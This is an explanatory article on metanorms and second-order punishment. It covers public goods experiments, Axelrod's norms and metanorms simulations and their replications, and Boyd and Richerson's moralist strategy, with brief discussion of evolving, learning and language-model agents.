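# Punishing Non-Punishers: Metanorms and Second-Order Punishment among Artificial Agents

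## Cooperation, costly punishment and the second-order free-rider problem

A metanorm requires the members of a group to punish anyone who breaks a rule, and other members punish those who fail to do so. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this on a computer in 1986. He defined a norm purely by behaviour, so a rule can count as a norm without benefiting anyone. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) report in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* that, under his definition, a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise.

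Metanorms matter because punishment is costly to the punisher. A group can sustain cooperation by punishing defectors, the members who take the benefits of cooperation without doing their share. But whoever punishes gives up time, money or goodwill while the whole group benefits, so each member would rather leave the job to someone else. Economists and biologists have long studied this problem using small games with numerical costs. Computer scientists now run the same games with artificial agents, from simple evolving programs to agents built on large language models.

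### The public goods game

Four players have 20 tokens each. Each decides how many to keep and how many to contribute to a common project, without seeing the others' choices. A kept token is worth one token to its owner. A contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including the contributor, so the group receives 1.6 tokens but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If every player contributes either everything or nothing, they earn the following:

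| Players who contribute all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

If the other three players all contribute, the fourth earns 32 tokens by contributing and 44 by keeping everything. If none of the others contributes, the fourth earns 8 by contributing and 20 by keeping everything. Keeping everything earns a player 12 tokens more whatever the others do. If all four players keep everything, each earns 20 tokens, and the group total is the lowest in the table.

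More generally, with n players, an endowment of y tokens and a return of a per contributed token, player i earns

π_i = y − g_i + a(g_1 + … + g_n),

where g_i is that player's contribution. One more contributed token changes the player's own earnings by a − 1 and the group's by na − 1. A dilemma exists whenever a < 1 < na. In the example the two values are −0.6 and +0.6.

People start out less selfishly than this. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of twelve earlier experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment. But by the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing.

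### Adding a punishment stage

Peer punishment adds a second stage to each round, in which players see what each of the others contributed and may pay to reduce another player's earnings. No one receives the tokens the target loses. The important quantities are the punisher's cost, the target's loss, and the ratio of loss to cost. *In Broad Daylight* (Kamei and Putterman) uses a common setting in which one point spent removes three from the target.

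The ratio determines how much punishers must spend to deter free riding. In the worked example, a player gains 12 tokens by free riding, so the others must together spend more than 4 tokens at 3:1, or more than 12 at 1:1, to make it unprofitable. The ratio also determines whether punishment can narrow the payoff gap between punisher and target. At 1:1 both lose the same amount, so the gap doesn't change. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) used this fact in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* to separate motives for punishing.

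The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran the best-known test in early 1996 and published it in 2000. Their 112 students played the game above for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each punishment point took ten percent of the target's first-stage earnings, and the punisher's cost rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten, so the ratio of damage to cost was not a flat 3:1. If a lone free rider held 44 tokens, the first point would destroy 4.4 tokens at a cost of 1, and ten points would destroy all 44 at a cost of 30.

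Forty of the students stayed in fixed groups, and the computer reshuffled the other 72 every round. Contributions appeared on the screen without lasting identities, so nobody could build a reputation, and everyone knew which round was the last. A player who cares only about money never punishes in the last round, since there is no later behaviour to influence. Without the threat of punishment, nobody contributes in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The standard prediction was therefore zero contributions, with or without the punishment stage.

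The students instead contributed an average of 17.0 tokens in the fixed groups when they could punish and 7.5 when they could not; in the reshuffled groups, they contributed 11.5 and 3.7. In the last round of the fixed groups with punishment, 82.5 percent gave all 20 tokens; in the last round without it, 53 percent of the same students gave nothing. The further someone's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more punishment they received. When the punishment stage came second in a session, contributions jumped in its first round, before anyone had been punished, so part of the increase came from the expectation of punishment alone. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) reports that several later studies, including Fehr and Gächter (2002), confirmed the main findings.

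Higher contributions don't always mean higher earnings, because the punishers' costs and the targets' losses both reduce the group's total. Cinyabuguma and colleagues reanalyzed Fehr and Gächter's data and found that people earned less on average with punishment than without it (23.74 versus 24.48 in the fixed groups, and 18.98 versus 22.24 in the reshuffled ones). Groups with punishment earned less in the early rounds and more in the later ones, so a longer game might have reversed the result. Some of the losses came from antisocial punishment, which targets members who cooperate.

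A much larger experiment suggests that peer punishment fairly reliably raises contributions, but that whether it leaves the group richer depends on the game. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 people for 360 versions of the game, varying 14 features such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment. Average efficiency, on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everybody contributes everything), fell from 0.71 to 0.63. A second wave with new conditions showed a smaller and statistically borderline fall, from 0.72 to 0.68. The effect on efficiency varied widely, with a drop from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and a rise from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The most useful predictor of the effect was whether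 players could communicate.

### The second-order free rider

All of this assumes that somebody pays to punish. In the worked example with one defector and a 3:1 ratio, the defector has 44 tokens and the three contributors have 24 each. If each contributor spends 2 tokens on punishment, the defector loses 18 and ends with 26, which is 6 fewer than it would have earned by contributing.

If one contributor keeps those 2 tokens instead of punishing, that player ends with 24, and the two who still punish end with 22 each. A member who cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing defectors to others is a second-order free rider. The defector now loses only 12 tokens and ends with 32, exactly what it would have earned by contributing, so punishment no longer makes defecting worse than contributing.

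Suppose the defector reforms anyway and everyone contributes in the next round. All four then earn 32 tokens, whether or not they punished. Over the two rounds, the punishers have 54 tokens each and the second-order free rider has 56. If nobody had punished and the defector had kept defecting, each of the three contributors would have had 48. Deterrence is therefore itself a public good, since every contributor gains from the punishment and gains most if someone else pays for it.

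The exception is a player who will meet the same defector again and whose own 2 tokens decide whether the defector cooperates. That player gets 8 extra tokens in the next round for the 2 spent. This selfish reason to punish weakens in larger groups, where one player's share of the punishment rarely changes the defector's behavior. It disappears in the last round and among strangers who will not meet again.

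An obvious remedy is to punish the second-order free rider too. For example, one of the two punishers could spend 1 more token to take 3 from the player who did not punish.

| Contributor | Spends on the defector | Spends on the non-punisher | Loses to punishment | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes nobody | 0 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| Punishes the defector only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Punishes the defector and the non-punisher | 2 | 1 | 0 | 21 |

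Sparing the defector is no longer worthwhile, since 21 is less than 22. But the player who punished the defector and ignored the non-punisher now does best. Punishing non-punishers therefore seems only to move the problem up one level. Someone could spend another token on punishing that player, but then someone would have to punish those who did not, and so on without end.

The free-rider problem may not simply repeat at each higher order, because the cost of punishing can fall. In the example, it falls from 2 tokens to 1. Cinyabuguma and colleagues describe a line of evolutionary theory that builds on this, in which few members defect when most punish, so occasions to punish a defector are rare and occasions to punish a non-punisher are rarer still. The moralist strategy, which punishes defectors, non-punishers and those who spare non-punishers, relies on these lower costs. Axelrod's model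 ended the regress by assuming that each agent has a single inclination to punish, which applies to both defectors and non-punishers.

People often punish even when they do not profit from it. Weber and colleagues first sorted participants by whether they would match the contributions of others, then had them play a single round with strangers. Among those who met someone who had given less than they had, 57 percent of the free-riding type punished, compared with 44 percent of the conditional cooperators. The comparison includes only 46 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference, but it gives no sign that people who free-ride on contributions also free-ride on punishment. Both types reported more anger the further others' contributions fell below their own. An artificial agent will be similarly ready to punish only if selection, training or instructions make it so.

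### Missing enforcement and wrongful enforcement

Researchers use "second-order punishment" for two different acts. Kamei and Putterman distinguish punishment for omission, which targets members who let a defector go unpunished, from punishment for commission, which targets members who punished a cooperator. Only punishment for omission addresses the second-order free-rider problem. Punishment for commission can restrain people who misuse their power to punish, but it gives nobody a reason to sacrifice payoff to punish a defector. The ability to punish punishers also allows counter-punishment, in which a punished member retaliates against the punisher and further reduces the payoff from enforcement.

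The kinds of second-order punishment a group member can carry out depend on what that member can see. In Fehr and Gächter's design, nobody learned who had punished whom, so players could only guess at whom to retaliate against. If players learn only who punished them, they can retaliate but cannot punish a non-punisher or defend a third party. With full information, they can do all three. Kamei and Putterman tested several such arrangements with groups of four over fifteen rounds. Cooperation and earnings suffered when players had a separate stage for retaliating against their own punishers and no record of earlier rounds. Both improved when everyone could see and punish everyone and the screen showed reminders of past conduct.

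An experiment can therefore permit second-order punishment and contain hardly any punishment of non-punishers. Cinyabuguma and colleagues showed 128 students, after every third round, how much each player had punished low, average and high contributors, and let them punish one another on that basis. Players who had punished anybody were more likely to be punished than those who had punished nobody. Where students saw the records of their own group, a dollar spent punishing a high contributor drew 17 to 19 cents of punishment in return, and a dollar spent punishing a low contributor drew 6 to 7 cents. The students mainly punished people for punishing high contributors, sometimes took revenge for the punishment of low contributors, and let second-order free riders off, so they did not develop a metanorm on their own. The published version, *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?*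 (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2006), reports that contributions and efficiency rose slightly but not significantly.

### Costs and punishments for artificial agents

The arithmetic above also applies to artificial agents, provided that "cost" means something for the agent that bears it. Its meaning differs between programs whose strategies evolve, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and agents run by language models.

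An evolving agent follows a fixed strategy, such as contributing and punishing every defector, and does not deliberate. Its payoff acts as fitness: strategies that earn more spread, either because successful agents leave more copies or because other agents imitate them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, set out the payoffs for a group with j_D defectors and j_P punishers. Every member receives the same share S of the common pool, and the totals are

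- cooperator: S − c
- defector: S − βj_P
- punisher: S − c − γj_D

Here c is the contribution, β is the fine that each punisher imposes on each defector, and γ is the punisher's cost of imposing it, with β > γ > 0. A punisher earns γ less than a cooperator for every defector in the group, so cooperators tend to replace punishers. Once the defectors have died out, the two strategies earn the same, and chance alone can lead cooperators to replace punishers, leaving fewer players to punish defectors when they return.

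Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. When one agent punishes another, the designer can subtract some reward from the punisher and more from the target, or can build both losses into a simulated world, for instance as lost time. Timing makes the free-rider problem worse, because the punisher loses reward at once, while the benefit of a reformed defector comes later and goes to the whole group. An agent that gives little weight to later reward will tend to learn not to punish.

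In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran fifteen-round games with seven language-model agents, each receiving 20 tokens a round. The prompts gave the agents the rules and the record of recent rounds but set no goal. The agents first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 more tokens to keep or spend, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and divided among the group's members. If all seven agents join the same group, each gets back only about 0.23 tokens for every token contributed, so holding back is more tempting than in the four-player example. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the second-order dilemma also arises here, because an agent might prefer that others pay for enforcement.

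These tokens exist only as numbers in a text. Losing them does not reduce the number of copies of the model or change its learned parameters, so the loss influences the agent's choice only as far as its training or instructions lead it to treat tokens as worth having. Punishment can have more practical consequences on a shared system where an operator or the other agents can withdraw an agent's access to a tool, a message channel or the whole platform.

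## Axelrod's metanorms game and what later replications found

In Axelrod's norms game, agents can break a norm and punish one another for breaking it. In his metanorms game, they can also punish anyone who sees a violation and doesn't punish it. Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, ran each game five times for 100 generations. The norm took hold in all five runs of the metanorms game but in only one run of the norms game. Researchers who later rebuilt the model and ran it for up to a million generations found that the norm often collapses even in the metanorms game.

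### The norms game

Each of the twenty agents has a boldness, which is its readiness to defect, and a vengefulness, which is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. Both traits take one of eight evenly spaced values from 0/7 to 7/7. The program stores each value as three bits and draws the starting values at random.

In each generation, every agent gets four chances to defect. For each chance the program draws a number S between 0 and 1, the probability that any given agent will see the defection. The agent defects if its boldness exceeds S, so an agent with boldness 2/7 defects only when each of the others has less than a 29 percent chance of seeing it. The payoffs are

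- T = 3 for the defector
- H = −1 for each of the other 19 agents
- P = −9 for the defector, each time another agent punishes it
- E = −2 for the punisher, each time it punishes.

Axelrod illustrated the scoring with an agent that had boldness 2/7 and vengefulness 4/7. Over one generation it scored −60:

| Event | Points each time | Times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It defects | +3 | 1 | +3 |
| Another agent punishes it | −9 | 1 | −9 |
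| Another agent defects | −1 | 36 | −36 |
| It punishes a defector | −2 | 9 | −18 |
| Score | | | −60 |

The agent would have scored −54 if it had not defected and −42 if it had punished nobody. It lost three times as many points by punishing others as it did by defecting.

After the four rounds, an agent scoring at least one standard deviation above the average leaves two copies, an agent scoring at least one standard deviation below it leaves none, and the rest leave one each. The program then adds or removes agents to bring the population back to 20. Each copied bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping. With six bits per agent, about one bit in the population changes per generation.

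### Why the norm collapses

Average vengefulness starts near 0.5. A defection with S = 0.5 then draws about 19 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.75 punishments, so the defector loses about 43 points after gaining only 3 from defecting. Bold agents get the lowest scores and leave no copies, so average boldness drops quickly.

Vengefulness falls next, and more gradually. Second-order free riders keep the 2 points that punishers lose with each punishment, so their strategy spreads as long as there are defections left to punish.

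Boldness returns when vengefulness has almost disappeared. At S = 0.5, a defector can expect to lose 85.5 points times the average vengefulness, so defecting brings a net gain once that average is below about 0.035. A single mutation can then produce a bold agent that gains 3 points, takes 1 point from everyone else, and goes unpunished. In *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) traced a run in which boldness stayed low until about generation 60 and then rose sharply to 1.

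The population rarely recovers from this state. Suppose everyone defects at every chance and one mutant punishes every defection it sees. The mutant sees about half of the 76 defections by the others and loses 76 points by punishing them, while each other agent loses only 18 points from the punishment. Because the mutant does far worse than the agents it punishes, its vengefulness disappears again.

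After 100 generations, two of Axelrod's five runs had high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two had low levels of both, and one had high vengefulness and very little boldness. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse, though five runs with three different outcomes were weak evidence for this. Galan and Izquierdo later confirmed his conclusion with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, almost all of which ended in collapse. Axelrod's two runs with low levels of both traits would probably have collapsed too if they had continued.

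### Adding the metanorm

In the metanorms game, if an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the 18 agents other than the defector and the non-punisher notices the omission with the same probability S. An agent that notices the omission punishes the non-punisher with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. When it does, the punisher loses 2 points and the non-punisher loses 9. Agents do not punish one another for sparing a non-punisher.

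All five of Axelrod's runs of the metanorms game ended with high vengefulness and low boldness. Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, ran the game 100 times with the metanorm and 100 times without it, for 1,000 generations each, and also found far less boldness and defection when the metanorm was present.

The payoffs determine when vengefulness benefits an agent. Suppose an agent has just seen a defection, and let V be the average vengefulness of the other agents.

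- If it punishes, it pays 2 points.
- If it does not, each of 18 agents may notice (probability S) and punish it (probability V) for 9 points, so it can expect to lose 18 × S × V × 9 = 162SV.
- Being more vengeful also means punishing more non-punishers. Each of the 18 others sees the defection with probability S and spares the defector with probability 1 − V, and the agent notices this with probability S and pays 2 points to punish it. That comes to 36S²(1 − V) per defection, or 36S(1 − V) for each defection the agent itself sees.

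Raising one's own vengefulness therefore pays if

162SV > 2 + 36S(1 − V).

At S = 0.5 this requires V to be above about 0.2. The required level rises as defections become harder to see:

| Chance S that a given agent sees the defection | Vengefulness pays if V is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | no value is high enough |

Galan and Izquierdo note that this calculation counts only the agent's own points, while selection compares agents with one another. Punishing someone also lowers a competitor's score, so it is slightly more advantageous than the formula indicates. Counting that effect lowers the threshold at S = 0.5 from 0.20 to about 0.16.

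The threshold explains why starting conditions matter. Twenty random draws almost never average as low as 0.2, so Axelrod's populations began well above it. Above the threshold, each agent gains by becoming more vengeful, which raises V and strengthens the incentive for everyone else. Below it, the process reverses and V falls. The metanorm can therefore protect existing enforcement, but it gives agents no reason to start enforcing. In a population where everyone defects and nobody punishes, it even makes things worse for a lone enforcer, which would lose about 76 points by punishing defectors and about 912 by punishing the agents that spared them, while each of the others would lose only about 234.

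### What happens in longer runs

Starting conditions matter less as a run gets longer. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, an online mathematical appendix, points out that mutation can turn any population into any other in a single step. The share of time a very long run spends in each state therefore does not depend on where it started. The practical question is whether the population spends most of that time with the norm or without it.

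Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm had taken hold in almost every run, as Axelrod reported. By the end it had collapsed in nearly 70 percent of them, according to Mahmoud and colleagues' summary.

The norm is vulnerable because it works so well that the remaining violations are hard to see. Suppose everyone else has a vengefulness of 1, and S is the chance that any given player sees a defection. A defector gains 3 points and takes 1 from each competitor, which puts it 4 points ahead. It can expect to lose 171S points to punishment while each punisher loses 2S, so its lead shrinks by 169S. Defecting therefore gives an advantage only when S is below 4/169, or about 0.024. Galan and Izquierdo found a stable state at exactly this level of boldness, with full vengefulness, and another where everyone defects and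 nobody punishes.

The stable state in which the norm holds is close to the point where the norm fails. When V = 1, the condition above means that an agent gains by punishing only if S is greater than about 0.012. If boldness drifts a little below 0.024, the few remaining defections are so well hidden that an agent can ignore one with little risk that anybody notices. Forgiving agents then spread because they lose no points by punishing. As V falls, agents can also safely ignore defections that are easier to see, so V falls faster.

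Chance can have the same effect. When nobody defects, every agent scores zero whatever its vengefulness, so selection favors neither high nor low vengefulness. Average vengefulness then drifts randomly as some agents happen to leave more copies than others. If it is low enough when the next bold mutant appears, the norm collapses.

### Small changes that reverse the result

Galan and Izquierdo also changed one feature of the metanorms game at a time, again with 1,000 runs for each version:

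| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | The norm collapsed much sooner and rarely recovered |
| Cost and fine for punishing non-punishers cut to a tenth | The norm collapsed quickly and stayed that way |
| Temptation raised from 3 to 10 | The norm held in almost all runs |
| Random pairs of agents compete to leave each copy | Collapse came quickly and was almost certain in the long run |

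The smaller fines are probably the most realistic change. Under Axelrod's payoffs, an agent can gain at most 3 points from defecting in a round but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo cite the sociologists Yamagishi and Takahashi, who observed that people may grumble at a colleague who arrives late but seldom at the colleagues who didn't complain. With the fine cut to 0.9 points and everyone else fully vengeful, punishing benefits an agent only if S is above about 0.12. Agents in such a population have no reason to defect when S is anywhere near that high, so the defections that occur are too unlikely to be seen to make punishing worthwhile.

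Raising the temptation to T = 10 makes defecting worthwhile for values of S up to 11/169, or about 0.065, so agents defect even when they are somewhat more likely to be seen. Others can then more easily see who fails to punish the defectors, and vengefulness remains advantageous. Metanorms may therefore maintain a norm that people are often tempted to break more easily than one that hardly anyone wants to break. Reducing the punishment for defectors has a similar effect.

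Axelrod never specified how agents reproduce when nobody defects and all scores are equal, and the choice makes a large difference. The standard deviation is then zero, so every agent counts as one standard deviation above the average. Galan and Izquierdo's program therefore gave every agent two copies and then deleted half of the copies at random. Mahmoud and colleagues gave every agent one copy instead, and only 128 of their 1,000 runs ended in collapse. They describe one population under the two-copy rule whose average vengefulness dropped from 0.71 to 0.55 in a single generation by chance.

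The mutation rate also has a complicated effect. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version, the norm collapsed in 13 percent of million-generation runs at a rate of 0.01, in 40 percent at 0.001, and in none at 0.0001. In a smaller series with ten runs per setting, collapses peaked at 80 percent, around a rate of 0.005. A lower rate gives vengefulness more time to drift between mutations, but it also makes the bold mutants that exploit low vengefulness rarer, which may be why the effect reverses. Mahmoud and colleagues leave the exact relationship open. When they removed mutation, the first generation determined the outcome, and some populations ended up both highly vengeful and highly bold.

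The figures of 70 and 13 percent therefore describe two versions of a computer program and don't estimate how often metanorms fail in general. They are less informative than the reason for the collapse, which is that agents in this model punish only because others might punish them for not doing so. That threat weakens when violations become rare or hard to see.

### Separating the two kinds of punishment

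In Axelrod's model, a single trait, vengefulness, governs the punishment of both defectors and non-punishers. He suspected that the system would break down if separate traits governed the two, because agents could first stop punishing non-punishers and then, once nobody did that any more, safely stop punishing defectors.

The payoffs partly support him. Let W be the other agents' average readiness to punish non-punishers, now treated as a separate trait. An agent gains by punishing a defector if 162SW is greater than 2, which at S = 0.5 requires W to be above only about 0.025. But an agent never gains by punishing a non-punisher, because it loses 2 points and avoids no punishment by doing so. Selection therefore pushes W down whenever an agent spares a defector. This seldom happens when almost everyone punishes, so the decline may be very slow, and W can fall a long way before agents no longer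 gain by punishing defectors.

Two simulations that treat the readiness to punish defectors and the readiness to punish non-punishers as separate traits seem to disagree about whether the second one lasts. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, found that the readiness to punish non-punishers fell to zero in every simulation of a large population in which all agents were connected. Prietula and Conway found that it settled about 40 percent below the readiness to punish defectors, while boldness, vengefulness and the number of defections did not differ significantly from the single-trait version. Within a single group, their results show only that the separated system needs less punishment of non-punishers to reach the same level of cooperation, though they call it more efficient and effective.

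Differences in design could explain much of this. Sobkowicz's agents lost payoff for staying vigilant, whether or not anyone broke the norm, so readiness to enforce was always a disadvantage unless something rewarded it. Prietula and Conway's agents lost payoff only when they punished. Once defections were rare, being ready to punish non-punishers barely reduced their payoff, so selection had little effect on that trait. Mutation alone would pull it towards the middle of its range. If vengefulness towards defectors was near its maximum, a level 40 percent lower would be close to that midpoint. The figure may therefore reflect mutation more than any useful balance between the two traits, though Prietula and Conway did not test this.

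Sobkowicz's norm also survived more often than the zero suggests. In that model, only one agent punished each offence, and a single enforcer could reach the whole population without losing points for each punishment. Rare mutants were therefore enough to sustain the threat against non-punishers. Agents stayed vengeful if the fine for not punishing exceeded the cost of vigilance, and they obeyed the norm if the fine for defecting exceeded the temptation. In Axelrod's game, a lone enforcer loses 2 points for every punishment, so a few mutants could not sustain the threat.

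Neither study shows whether separate traits can sustain a norm in Axelrod's game for long. Prietula and Conway stopped their simulations after 1,000 generations, and the norm in Galan and Izquierdo's linked version often lasted far longer than that before it collapsed. Galan and Izquierdo expect the norm to fail without the link because second-order free riders would have an advantage, but they did not simulate this case.

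Separation made a clearer difference in Prietula and Conway's two-group version of the game. The strong group had 20 members and the weak group 10. A defection hurt only the other group, and only the other group could punish it. A weak defector lost 9 points when punished, and a strong defector lost 3. Agents could also punish members of their own group for failing to punish. Without metanorms, both groups defected freely. With a single vengefulness trait, average boldness fell somewhat but stayed above the midpoint of its range, and the strong group defected more than the weak one.

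With separate traits, the weak group's average boldness dropped to 1.61 on the scale from 0 to 7, while the strong group defected as before. The strong agents had become more vengeful towards the weak ones and punished their own non-punishers only lightly. More flexible enforcement helped the strong group stop the weak group from defecting while continuing to defect itself.

### Who copies whom, and who sees what

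Axelrod's program deletes unsuccessful agents and duplicates successful ones. No central program can do this in systems such as file-sharing and sensor networks, so Mahmoud and colleagues let agents with poor scores copy the strategies of better ones. When agents copied the single highest scorer, the norm held for 100 steps but collapsed over a million. The highest scorer was often an agent that had skipped a punishment and, by luck, had not been punished for it, and the others then copied its strategy. When agents instead copied a randomly chosen agent with an above-average score, the norm held in every run of a million steps.

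Copying still requires agents to know one another's scores and strategies, which are often private in real systems. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also designed a version in which agents use reinforcement learning to adjust their boldness and vengefulness from their own experience.

Mahmoud and colleagues also questioned Axelrod's assumption that an agent can punish a non-punisher without having seen the defection that the non-punisher ignored. When they allowed only agents that had seen the defection to do this, the norm in their copying model collapsed again. A likely reason is that the expected loss from not punishing falls from 162SV to 162S²V if an agent must separately see both the defection and the failure to punish it. Even with everyone else fully vengeful, punishing is then worthwhile only if S is above about 0.11, compared with 0.012 in the original game. Metanorms thus depend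 heavily on how much the agents can observe.

Networks also limit observation. Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, placed 50 agents on about 6,000 networks and ran the metanorms game for 50,000 generations. A defection still hurt everyone, but only agents linked to the defector could see and punish it. An agent could punish a non-punisher only if it, the non-punisher and the defector were all linked to one another.

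The norm did better on networks with many such groups of three, and worse where agents had more links but no more of these groups. An extra link gives an agent another neighbour whose defections it may have to punish, but others can check whether the agent did so only if that neighbour is also linked to the agent's other neighbours. The populations spent nearly all their time with the norm either firmly in place or fully collapsed. Galán and colleagues used the same payoffs on two sample networks, and the norm was in place 95 percent of the time on one and collapsed 95 percent of the time on the other.

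Sobkowicz also tried networks of 2,000 agents with roughly 5 to 20 neighbours each. The results depended on the number of neighbours but hardly on the type of network. Some agents broke the norm even when the fine was larger than the temptation, because few of their neighbours were willing to enforce it. In most cases the agents with the highest payoffs broke the norm and punished others for breaking it. Sobkowicz then replaced the metanorm with a bounty, in which enforcers shared part of the fine. The results were similar overall, but with larger bounties, boldness and vengefulness rose together as the temptation grew, because enforcers now gained from every violation.

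### What the agents enforce

Vengefulness raises an agent's payoff when 162SV > 2 + 36S(1 − V), a condition that contains neither the temptation T nor the harm H. An agent punishes because other agents would punish it for not doing so, and this incentive does not depend on whether the forbidden act hurts anybody. In Axelrod's game the forbidden act is defection, which harms the group, but the same enforcement could support a useless or cruel rule. His examples include duelling, lynching and political denunciation. Denunciation is the closest match to the metanorms game, because refusing to join in against the accused is itself treated as an offence.

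## Why punishing non-punishers can stabilise any behaviour

Axelrod's metanorm can enforce useless rules as well as useful ones. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, reached a more general version of this result. Its "moralist" strategy punishes both violators and non-punishers. Once moralists are common, they can sustain almost any behaviour, including one that leaves every member of the group worse off.

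### Boyd and Richerson's model

Two partners can keep each other cooperating if each refuses to help after the other has refused. In a larger group, this also hurts members who cooperated. Sripada (2005), in *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems*, describes ten players who agree to cooperate only as long as everyone else does. When one defects, the other nine have to stop cooperating, which hurts them as well as the defector. Boyd and Richerson instead let members punish a defector directly.

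In their model, members of a large population form groups at random. In each round they first decide whether to cooperate and then whom to punish, and the group may go on to another round. A member who means to cooperate sometimes defects by mistake. Strategies that earn more become more common over time. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, later gave four of these strategies to language models:

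- A cooperator-punisher always cooperates and punishes defectors.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until someone punishes it, then cooperates from then on. It never punishes.
- An easy-going cooperator always cooperates and never punishes.
- A moralist always cooperates and punishes defectors, non-punishers, and those who fail to punish non-punishers.

The easy-going cooperator is a second-order free rider because it cooperates but does not punish defectors. Moralists punish it for this, so among them it loses its advantage over the cooperator-punisher.

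### How one rule ends the regress

A moralist follows a single rule: do the required act, and punish anyone who has broken this rule. Because the rule includes the duty to punish, an agent that spares a violator also breaks it, as does an agent that spares that agent, and so on. If each order of punishment has a separate rule, nobody enforces the last one. Axelrod's agents had this gap, since they could spare a non-punisher without risking punishment.

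An agent can follow the rule without endless reasoning, because it only has to keep track of which other agents are currently in breach. It then faces the same choice every time, which is to take a small loss to punish one offender or become an offender and be punished by everyone else.

Suppose a group has n agents, the act costs c, and each punishment takes f from the target and k from the punisher. If all the others are moralists, then

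- doing the act pays if (n − 1)f > c
- punishing an offender pays if (n − 2)f > k.

The second condition is the same whether the offender skipped the act, spared a violator or spared a non-punisher. Both conditions are easy to meet in a large group, because the fines on an offender add up while each punisher pays only for the fines it imposes.

Mistakes help moralists persist. If no agent ever made a mistake, easy-going cooperators would earn as much as moralists and could replace them by chance. Occasional mistakes reveal which agents do not punish, so moralists can punish them.

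### A useless act that nobody can afford to skip

Suppose ten agents can each perform an act that costs 5 tokens and benefits nobody. Each punishment takes 3 tokens from the target and 1 from the punisher, and an agent punishes each offender once per round. If the other nine are moralists, an agent that skips the act saves 5 tokens and loses 27. An agent that performs the act but spares a violator saves 1 token and loses 24 because the remaining eight punish it. So all ten perform the act, and the group loses 50 tokens every round.

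Now let the act also affect the others, by giving each of them 2 tokens or taking 2 from each:

| Effect on each other member | Each earns if all comply | A lone deviator earns | Cost of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 13 | −9 | 22 |
| 0 | −5 | −27 | 22 |
| −2 | −23 | −45 | 22 |

If nobody performed the act, everyone would earn zero. When everyone performs it, each agent earns 13 tokens if the act is useful and loses 23 if it is harmful, yet deviating costs 22 tokens in every case. An agent receives the benefit or harm of the other nine acts whether or not it deviates, so this amount does not affect which option leaves it better off.

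The same cancellation appears in the algebra of a later model by Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*. In groups of N people, each contribution costs C and produces a benefit B that all members share equally. A share p₁ of the population punishes defectors, each punishment takes ρ from the target, and people fail to do what they intend with probability e. The difference between a cooperator's and a defector's payoff is

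(1 − e)[N p₁(1 − e)ρ − C].

For a behaviour to be stable, the punishment for not contributing has to outweigh the personal cost of contributing. This condition does not depend on B, the contribution's benefit to the group.

People can also enforce a destructive norm in the laboratory. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a variant of the public goods game in which contributing was destructive. When punishment was possible, some participants contributed anyway and tended to punish those who did not. Many others contributed very little, so the norm was only partly followed. The experiment used ordinary peer punishment, without a metanorm.

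### Starting a norm and ending one

Moralists do well only in company. A lone moralist among nine violators pays 5 tokens for the act and 9 to punish them, while each violator loses only 3. If m of the other nine agents are moralists, an agent has these options:

| Other moralists (m) | Cost of being a moralist | Cost of being a violator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 |
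| 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 18 |
| 9 | 5 | 27 |

An agent gains by being a moralist if

mf > c + (n − 1 − m)k,

which here requires at least four others. Five agents that start together can therefore establish the norm, since each of them has four companions. To end it, seven have to stop together. If only six stop, four moralists remain, and each of the six would do better to rejoin them.

These numbers do not depend on how the act affects the others. It takes five agents to start a norm and seven to end it, whether the norm is useful, useless or harmful. The numbers grow with the size of the group. Among 101 agents with the same costs, an agent is better off becoming a moralist only if at least 27 others already are.

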